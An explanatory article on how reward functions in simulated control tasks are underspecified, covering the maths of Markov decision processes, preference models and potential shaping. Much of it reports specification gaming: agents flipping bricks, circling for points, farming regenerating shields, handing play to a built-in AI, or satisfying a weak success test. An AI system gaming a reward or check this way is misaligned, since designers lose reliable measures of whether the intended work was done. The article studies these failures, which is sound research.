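# Underspecified reward functions in simulated control tasks: how the ambiguity arises and how behaviour can resolve it

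## What a reward function specifies and what it can leave open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated body, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. The reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns the highest total over time. Engineers write this function by hand for many simulated tasks. They can also infer it from what people do (inverse reinforcement learning) or from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better.

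In each case the reward stands in for what the designer or user wanted, which nobody can observe directly. The method rests on an idea that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents as the reward hypothesis, that designers can state goals as reward signals for an agent to maximise. In a maze, for instance, a reward of −1 per time step makes the shortest path the best one. But even if some reward could express the goal, the designer may have written a different one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the reward function that represents the designer's preferences from the proxy that the agent optimises, which only approximates it. The first is the intended reward, which would rank behaviours as the designer or user would on reflection. Most work in this area assumes that such a reward exists.

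### A simulated control task

In the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, a standard task in the Gymnasium software library, the agent must make a four-legged body 75 cm tall walk to the right. The state is the condition of the simulated world at one moment, and the agent receives it as 105 numbers giving positions, velocities and contact forces. An action is a set of eight torques, one for each hinge in the legs. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Each step covers 0.05 seconds, and an episode runs for at most 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time.

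A physics engine supplies the dynamics. The one under the ant is MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the engine, the company acquired it in October 2021 and opened its source code in May 2022; a single function in it advances the whole simulation by one time step. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes MuJoCo as still widely used for control, manipulation and walking. Another common choice is PyBullet, which Coumans, Bai and Hsu, in *pybullet 3.2.7*, describe as a Python module for physics simulation, robotics and reinforcement learning. Nothing in the physics determines what the body ought to do. The task's author adds that separately, and for the ant it comes to one line:

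reward = 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖²

The 1 is added for each step on which the torso stays between 0.2 and 1 metre off the ground, v is the speed to the right, a is the list of torques and F is the list of contact forces. The weights set the trade-offs between these terms, and someone had to choose them. At the defaults, an extra metre per second offsets two units of squared torque. The formula has no term for the gait, for sideways drift, or for which way up the torso is, so two ways of moving that match in speed, squared torque and contact forces receive the same reward even if they look very different.

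Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the standard formal package, the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

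return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now, while with γ = 1 rewards count equally at every step. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the optimal policy need not be unique. When several policies are optimal, the reward does not favour any of them over the others, and which one the agent learns depends on details of the training procedure.

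### Features and choice rules

A feature is a measured aspect of behaviour, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features. In the Farama Foundation's *Pusher*, a simulated arm controlled by seven joint torques pushes a cylinder to a goal position. Its reward is linear, with default weights of 0.5 for closeness of the fingertip to the object, 1 for closeness of the object to the goal, and 0.1 for keeping the torques small.

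Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a linear reward for a simulated seven-joint arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Their features include the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup is. Other features concern an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which have no bearing on the task and whose true weights are zero. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w the list of weights, then

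R(s) = w · φ(s), and for a whole trajectory τ, R(τ) = w · φ(τ),

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the way, here without discounting. The attraction is obvious: the unknown shrinks from a number for every possible state to a handful of weights. The price is that a consideration missing from the feature list cannot have a weight at all.

Anyone who wants to infer those weights from a person also needs a behaviour model, meaning an assumed link between the person's reward and what the person does or answers. The crudest assumes that people always do what is best by their own reward. A more forgiving and very common one treats them as Boltzmann-rational: they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are likelier but mistakes happen. For trajectories,

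P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′)),

with the sum running over all the trajectories τ′ that the person could have chosen. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the choices concentrate on the best. When the options are just two behaviours, A and B, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A over B) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))].

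Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β R(A)) gives an expression that depends on the returns only through their difference, R(A) − R(B). A comparison therefore gives information about the gap between two returns but not about their level.

### What "underspecified" means

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) define the solution to a problem as underspecified if many distinct solutions solve the problem equally well. Their simplest case is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The definition applies both to a reward function that an engineer writes and to the data from which a machine infers one.

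A written reward is underspecified when it rewards the same behaviour as the intended reward in the situations the designer foresaw, but different behaviour in some other situation the agent may meet. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, trains a system to recognise them, and bases the reward on its output. When the robot comes to lava, the system's classification is meaningless, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same driving as Alice's reward on every site she had in mind.

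A written reward function returns a number for every input, including lava, but it can still be an incomplete specification of what the designer intended. Alice chose the numbers for grass and dirt, but nobody chose the number for lava, and an optimiser exploits chosen and unchosen numbers alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the agent should treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer was thinking of. The reward is then evidence of the designer's intention, just as a demonstration is.

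A data set is underspecified when, under a given behaviour model, two or more rewards explain it equally well but would require different behaviour in some situation where the difference matters. The second condition excludes harmless differences among the many rewards that fit any one policy. For example, doubling every weight changes no optimal policy. The problem is familiar with or without this condition, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states without qualification that inverse reinforcement learning is underspecified.

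The coffee cup example shows how this can happen with an ordinary teacher. In the scenario that opens *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person demonstrates the carrying task while concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes the laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the distance to the laptop, or may care a good deal but have had no attention to spare for it. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own reliability βᵢ in the Boltzmann rule, so that the weight wᵢ enters the formula only through the product βᵢwᵢ. The product is zero if the person is indifferent (wᵢ = 0) or inattentive (βᵢ = 0). If the person was inattentive, every possible weight on laptop distance gives the demonstrations the same probability, so further demonstrations by the same distracted teacher add no information about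 that weight. Merker and colleagues call laptop distance an "underspecified feature" in such a case, meaning that the data leave its weight open.

### Faults that resemble underspecification

A plainly wrong reward misranks behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. If the ant's forward term has the wrong sign, the ant walks left in the first trial, and the designer notices and fixes it. An underspecified reward passes the designer's own trials, more or less by definition, so those trials are poor protection against it. The terms are used loosely, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts every objective that fails to capture the designer's intentions under "goal misspecification" and names under-specification as a frequent cause. Accidents with hand-written rewards include many from plainly wrong rewards and many from underspecified ones.

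D'Amour and colleagues offer a practical way to tell whether a predictor's training task conflicts with its intended use or is underspecified. If it conflicts, identically trained models should all show the same defect. If it is underspecified, models that differ only in their random starting point can score similarly in training and then behave differently in new conditions. This test applies only partly to rewards. When a written reward scores two behaviours equally, agents trained from different starting points may well settle on different ones. But if the reward gives lava a value that Alice never chose, every competent agent responds to that value in the same way, so their agreement does not show what she meant.

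How sparse a reward is and how well it captures the intention are separate questions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) built three MuJoCo tasks for a simulated Franka arm (push, slide, and pick-and-place) and gave each both a sparse and a dense reward. The sparse version is binary and depends only on whether the object is at its goal, while a dense one also grades the steps on the way. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because of what Gammelli and colleagues describe as credit assignment. In chess, for example, the result arrives at the end of the game, and the agent has to work out which moves led to it. A sparse reward can still match the intention perfectly if all that matters is whether the object arrives. A dense reward can miss the intention, as the ant's does when it delivers a number on each of 1,000 steps but has no term for the torso being upside down.

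An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, and this is the hardest case to keep separate from an underspecified reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. The reward is positive for the correct next sphere and negative for an incorrect one, as the designers intended. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it, which earns the same reward as pursuing the correct order itself. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always takes an incorrect order, the agent kept following. It avoided obstacles skilfully but accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward.

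As with underspecification, two goals fit the training experience, but here the reward is also correct in the new situation and only the policy is left open. This suggests a way to tell the two faults apart, which is to run the agent in the new situation and score it with the reward function. If the score collapses while the agent competently does something else, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal. If the score stays high but the designer objects to the behaviour, the reward is at fault. A wrongly learned goal can sometimes be corrected without changing the reward. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents moved through a grid world with apples (+1) and monsters (−1 for a collision). Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting protective shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step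 episodes with the same reward did not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that both faults can occur in one system. In that case, a falling score does not show that the reward is correct.

### Three paths for a coffee cup

In a simplified version of the coffee task, the ambiguity is small enough to work through by hand. The arm can take three paths across the table, and two features describe each path as a whole. The first is 1 if the cup stays upright and 0 if it tips. The second is 1 if the arm stays far from the laptop and 0 if it passes close. Path P1 scores 1 on both features, P2 keeps the cup upright but passes close to the laptop, and P3 stays far from the laptop but tips the cup.

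There are two candidate rewards. H1 has weights (2, 0) and fits a person who cares only about an upright cup. H2 has weights (2, 2) and fits a person who cares equally about the laptop. Multiplying weights by features and adding gives the return of each path:

| Path | Upright | Far from laptop | Return under H1 | Return under H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| P2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
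| P3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No path beats P1 under either reward, so an arm that takes P1 behaves optimally whichever reward is intended. P2 earns the same as P1 under H1 but half as much under H2. P2 also earns 2 more than P3 under H1, while the two paths tie under H2.

Suppose H2 is the intended reward, but an engineer, thinking only of spills, writes H1. If the trained arm happens to take P1, the engineer notices nothing wrong. Training could as easily have produced an arm that takes P2, with the same reward under H1. If a box blocks P1, every policy that is optimal for H1 makes the arm carry the coffee close past the laptop, whereas H2 does not favour that route over P3.

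The same table illustrates the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Suppose a person guides the arm along P1. If we assume only that people take a best path, P1 is consistent with both rewards. The Boltzmann rule gives P1 a different probability under each reward, because a second path is equally good under H1 but not under H2. How much a single demonstration reveals about the reward therefore depends on the behaviour model as well as the behaviour.

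## How hand-written rewards go wrong in simulators

The engineer in the coffee example underspecified the task by leaving the laptop out of the reward. A designer can also reward something that tracks the goal only while the agent behaves as expected, or write a sensible reward for a simulator in which some unforeseen behaviour happens to earn more than the intended one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. The accounts were chosen for being surprising, so they are good evidence of how these failures work but not of how common they are.

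### An omitted feature

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The team therefore added rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, and 0.25 once that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

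In one version the arm flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. The program was measuring height from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna's *Specification gaming* identifies that point as the bottom face, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. The post implied that the reward grew with the height of this face, and a reader asked why the arm did not then put the upside-down brick on top of the other one. Krakovna replied that the arm received a fixed bonus for any height above 3 cm. Flipping the brick earned the whole bonus, so stacking it, which was harder, would not have increased the bonus.

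The reward had no feature for the brick's orientation. The behaviour the team intended hardly required one, because when an arm grips a brick and lifts it, every point on the brick rises, and the choice of reference point makes little difference. The lava example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues involves the same kind of omission. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to the task specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Krakovna suggests that a fuller specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

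Popov and colleagues encountered another failure that looks similar but probably has a different cause. The arm held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published weights, an arm that held the brick for all 150 steps could earn at most 75, while arms that reliably stacked the bricks earned over 100. If those weights applied, the reward favoured stacking, and the arm had not learned to give up the grasping reward to reach the stacking reward. The team overcame these problems, and the final arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

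### Proxies that hold only for expected behaviour

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Amodei and colleagues trained an agent with the score as its reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after being knocked over, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

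If each target is worth x points and the three return every T seconds, circling earns 3x every T seconds for as long as the game lasts. For a player who drives the course, more points mean more progress, but a boat that stays in one place can collect points without progressing. A simulated bicycle rode in circles for a related reason. Dharna and colleagues point out that a slightly different layout might never have produced the behaviour, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the reward function alone.

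A similar case arose in a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit in an army. Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded the agents for damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points. Damage and kills normally go together, because killing an enemy requires damaging it. But the units of one faction, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Samvelyan recalls that the agents would spare a Protoss unit they could have killed, let its shields recover, and damage it again. They could keep earning reward from the unit as long as it stayed alive.

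The third case comes from PAIRED, a training method in which one program, the adversary, designs tasks for two learners. The adversary should find tasks that are hard but possible. The ideal measure is regret, the gap between the best return anyone could achieve on a task and the return the learner actually gets. Nobody knows the best achievable return, so Dennis and colleagues substituted the return of a second learner, the antagonist:

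regret ≈ R(antagonist) − R(protagonist).

The adversary and the antagonist earn more when this gap widens, and the protagonist earns more when it narrows. The formula makes sense if both learners attempt the same task, as they do when the adversary lays out a game level in advance. Dennis and colleagues also tried the method in continuous control, where the adversary changed the resistance of a simulated robot's joint during the episode and so could respond to whichever learner it faced. *AI Finds A Way* reports that the adversary appeared to tell the two apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The measured regret grew, but training did not work. The researchers never established how the adversary distinguished the learners, though one possibility is that the two had begun to visit different states.

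### Quirks of the simulator

The StarCraft agents also found a way to win without fighting. Jakob Foerster recalls that in early experiments with no reward shaping, rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. But the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought rather well. The reward was a fair measure of winning, but the researchers also wanted the learned agents to do the winning, and nothing in the task required that. Samvelyan and colleagues fixed the boundary and left the reward unchanged. Dharna and colleagues remark that they would have classed the case as a flawed reward if the fix had been to penalise the handover, so the distinction between a faulty reward and a faulty environment depends largely on which one is repaired.

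Baker and colleagues trained teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the physics engine that also simulates the ant. In the first version, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp into a corner and out through the wall, where the seekers could not use it.

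A simulator setting that looks like a technical convenience can rule out unwanted behaviour. Walking tasks usually end the episode when the torso drops below a set height, mainly to save computing time and stabilise learning. Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to propel itself with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground.

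### Stronger agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether stronger agents exploit rewards more, which anecdotes cannot show. They used four simulators: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a "true" reward for each task and nine flawed proxies in all, trained agents on the proxies, and scored the agents on the true rewards. Their main measure of an agent's strength was the size of its neural network, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude.

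In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly, at a size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The clearest example is a simulated motorway with a slip road, where the true reward favours short commutes and the proxy favours a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars they controlled into traffic, while larger ones stopped those cars so that they never merged.

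An example with invented numbers shows why stopping earns more than merging. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone from 30 to 27 metres per second, the average speed of all 21 cars is 27. If the waiting car stops instead, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the passenger in the stopped car never gets to work.

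Pan and colleagues sorted their nine proxies by type, and the results suggest that a missing consideration is worse than a badly weighted one. Four proxies used the right considerations with the wrong weights, and the true reward fell for only one of them as networks grew. Four replaced or left out a consideration, and the true reward fell for three. The ninth measured speed only near the merge, and it failed too. Nine cases are too few for a rule, and one of the apparently harmless weightings, in Riverraid, did reduce the true reward when training ran for longer.

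Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues found that agents exploited proxies that correlated well with the true reward. They computed the correlation over 30 runs per network, and it was negative in only one of the environments they tested, the motorway task where speed replaced commute time in the reward. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network, but each detector did about as well as chance, or worse, on at least one task.

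One weakness of the study is that the researchers also wrote the "true" rewards. In the insulin case, the proxy is the patient's medical risk and the true reward is the cost of treatment, as a poorer patient might see it. The larger network reduced risk by giving more insulin, and whether that counts as a failure depends on whose intention is used as the standard. The other cases are easier to accept, and later work contains at least one result in the same direction. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model's estimates of progress to guide an agent in the dungeon game NetHack, where the task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented. According to Dharna and colleagues, it stayed on the first level, ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance. The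 success test checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. Agents trained with earlier, weaker methods had faced the same test without finding the flaw.

### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

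A simple reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise is correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, and 53% submitted one whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with 14 when they were in opposite corners. So at least 11 experts wrote a reward that worked in the easy layout but failed in the hard one, which is underspecification as the previous section defined it.

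One of these rewards gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being one but not the other, and −0.05 for being both. When the corners are far apart, the best policy is to stay at the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 on every step. Booth and colleagues trace most such errors to the habit of judging each state by itself. In their recorded comments, 83% of the experts did this, while only 30% mentioned cumulative reward, which the algorithm maximises.

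Trial and error also fits a reward to one particular learner. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for this grid by how well agents performed after training on them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. The study used one toy problem and a one-hour session. A professional would take longer, but their task would also involve far more than four numbers.

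### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, language models have often written the reward functions. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a short description of a task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and asks for a reward function in Python. It draws 16 candidates, trains an agent on each, and scores the agents with a fitness function F, a measure of success that comes with the benchmark. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, its score, and a record of how each component of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 more. After five rounds, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

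In symbols, Eureka searches for the reward R that maximises

F(A(R)),

where A(R) is the policy that training on R produces. The gain is real, and it is a gain in what Booth's experts did badly, namely choosing weights and functional forms that lead a learner to the goal. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka did better still when it started from a human reward, even a poor one. They suspect that people generally know which variables matter and are less good at combining them.

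F comes from the benchmark, and so does most of the system's information about the designer's intention. On the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, F records only success or failure. On the other tasks, many of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively, yet they scored higher than the human ones on F. A success test can thus accept very different rewards, and it misses any difference in behaviour that it does not measure. Ma and colleagues concede that F may not match what people want. When they had a person describe in words what was wrong with a humanoid's running, a large majority of 20 outside viewers preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower.

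Successors in 2025 kept this arrangement. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka implicitly depends on a fitness function, and *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) still grades its rewards with the benchmarks' own rewards. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) show that such a score can miss parts of an instruction. They wanted a humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target, but the humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package there. In their system, GPT-5 watches videos of the trained agent, scores it on each part of the instruction and revises the reward accordingly. On four whole-body tasks, this system succeeded about as often as Eureka and followed the instructions more closely.

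The improvement depends on the instructions, which the researchers wrote themselves for these four tasks. "Gently push" excludes throwing, but someone had to think to include it. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged from video how well each agent complied. There is less ambiguity than under a bare success test, and what remains depends on the wording of the prompt and on what a judge can see on a screen.

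*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows the limits of that judge. It compares six of these methods under matched conditions and separately tests 30 of their design choices, only four of which clearly helped. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether they had done the job. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient, and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Video does not show how hard a robot presses, and one robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

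The benchmarks' own rewards could be exploited too. Of 67 learned humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and two raters from the research team judged all nine unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm was not the only cause, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned comparable rewards on tasks meant to elicit walking and crawling. Although the panel of raters was small, few people would count rocking in place as walking.

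*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reruns Eureka's loop with GPT-6 Astra, but has the agent build the task environment and the evaluator before it designs any reward. The agent therefore writes the success test as well as the reward, and the test can reflect the designer's intention only as far as the request conveys it.

### Why not add the missing terms?

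Every case so far has an obvious repair, and in many of them the researchers made it. It is fair to ask whether a careful designer could have put the missing terms in from the start. For omissions the designer knows about, the answer is yes. Suppose the intended reward for a trajectory τ is

R*(τ) = w · φ(τ) + v ψ(τ),

where φ is the list of features the designer wrote down and ψ is one that is missing, such as whether the brick is upside down. Once somebody has seen a flipped brick, adding ψ takes a line of code and a guess at v.

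Before that, the trials don't show that the written reward is missing a term. If ψ has the same value on every run the designer watches, the last term adds the same constant to each run, and the written reward w · φ ranks them all correctly. Adjusting w cannot reveal the omission. Krakovna describes the assumptions behind such failures as details that "simply never occurred to the designer", so being careful does little to prevent them. More varied trials help because ψ is more likely to vary in them. A test with food and water in opposite corners would have exposed many of the faulty rewards in Booth's study. But given the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found, the absence of failures in a weaker agent is poor evidence about a stronger one.

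*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that each additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. The StarCraft damage reward was one such addition, meant to speed up learning. Repairs to the environment can also create exploits. The hide-and-seek researchers enclosed the playing area to stop the hiders running away, and the hiders later pushed ramps out through its walls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* formally defines a proxy reward as unhackable if no policy change that raises the proxy's expected return can lower the true expected return. Many natural simplifications of a reward do not meet this definition.

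Popov and colleagues found an alternative to adding reward terms. They started episodes at random points along successful attempts by an already trained controller, and the arm learned to stack within a million steps of experience from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks, with no shaping. Designers who can start episodes this way avoid the errors that come from shaping, but they still have to define success so that only a proper stack earns the reward.

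## Which reward functions produce the same behaviour

Because reward functions are so easy to get wrong, an alternative to writing one is to infer it from an expert's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses this problem. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible answer, whatever the expert did. Under that reward, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal.

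Other reward functions that fit the behaviour are nearly as useless. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the agent does what the expert did in the same state, and 0 otherwise. The expert is optimal under this reward too, but the reward merely records the expert's behaviour and gives no guidance in states the expert never visited. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes rewards of this kind and traces the question back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control actions reveal the coefficients of the cost they minimise.

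Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, then picked the one that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies are equally good. But the researchers added the preference for a wide margin themselves, and the expert's behaviour fits every reward in the set equally well. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the rewards differ.

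### Scale and constants

Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number, so the ranking of policies does not change. For example, a reward in pounds and the same reward in pence lead to the same behaviour.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step does not change which behaviour is best if the run never ends, because it raises every return by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). If episodes can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging them. In the maze with a reward of −1 per step, adding 2 gives the agent 1 for every step it stays inside, so the best policy is never to leave. Designers use this effect deliberately in walking tasks that end when the body falls. With a bonus of 1 per step, like the ant's, an agent that falls loses all later bonuses.

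### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is harmless, add up the extra terms along a trajectory, discounting each step as usual:

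[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term shrinks to zero in an endless run if the potentials are bounded, and it is zero in a run that ends because terminal states are assigned zero potential. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the state where the agent started.

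Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of potential shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds exactly c to the reward at each step. Terminal states must have zero potential, so this equivalence fails when episodes can end, and adding a constant can then change which behaviour is optimal.

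A corridor with three places illustrates the arithmetic. The agent starts at S and moves to M. From M it can either step back to S or go on to the goal, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and before shaping the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. In the shaped version, Φ(M) = 5 and the other potentials are zero. The last column gives the results if a designer instead adds a plain bonus of 4.5 for moving from S to M and changes nothing else.

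| | Original | Shaped, Φ(M) = 5 | Plain bonus of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from S to M | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Step from M to goal | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Step from M back to S | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Return for S, M, goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Return for one loop S, M, S | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Return for looping forever | 0 | 0 | about 23.7 |

Finishing from S still returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, even though the shaped reward gives a penalty of 4 for reaching the goal. A loop returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. The experts in Booth's study who judged each state by itself would probably have rejected this reward because of the penalty. Starting from M, the original return is 1 for going straight to the goal and 0.81 for going back to S first. Shaping lowers both by Φ(M), to −4 and −4.19, so the gap between them is still 0.19.

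Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping keeps near-optimal policies near-optimal, because it shifts every policy's value by the same amount. This matters in practice, since trained agents are seldom exactly optimal.

The plain bonus, by contrast, makes looping between S and M better than reaching the goal. Each trip from S to M earns 4.5 and the trip back carries no penalty, so looping forever earns 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, compared with 5.4 for finishing. Looping remains better unless the bonus is reduced to about 0.21 or less.

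The simulated bicycle that rode in circles had this fault. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because the agent earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. If the reward had been based on a potential that rises as the goal gets nearer, the agent would have lost that reward as it rode away.

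The StarCraft agents that let Protoss shields recover exploited a similar gap, since they received reward for damage but no penalty for regeneration. A potential equal to minus the enemy's remaining health and shields would have reduced their reward for each point regenerated.

In principle, the best potential Φ(s) is the highest return obtainable from s under the original reward. In the corridor, this gives Φ(M) = 1 and Φ(S) = 0.9. With this potential, the steps from S to M and from M to the goal both earn 0, while stepping back from M to S earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The agent learns of a mistake immediately instead of at the end of the episode. A sparse reward and a dense one can therefore describe the same task with very different numbers. Because the best returns aren't known in advance, Klassen suggests approximating them. Ng and colleagues did so in a grid world by using the distance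 to the goal, adjusted for the one move in five that goes astray.

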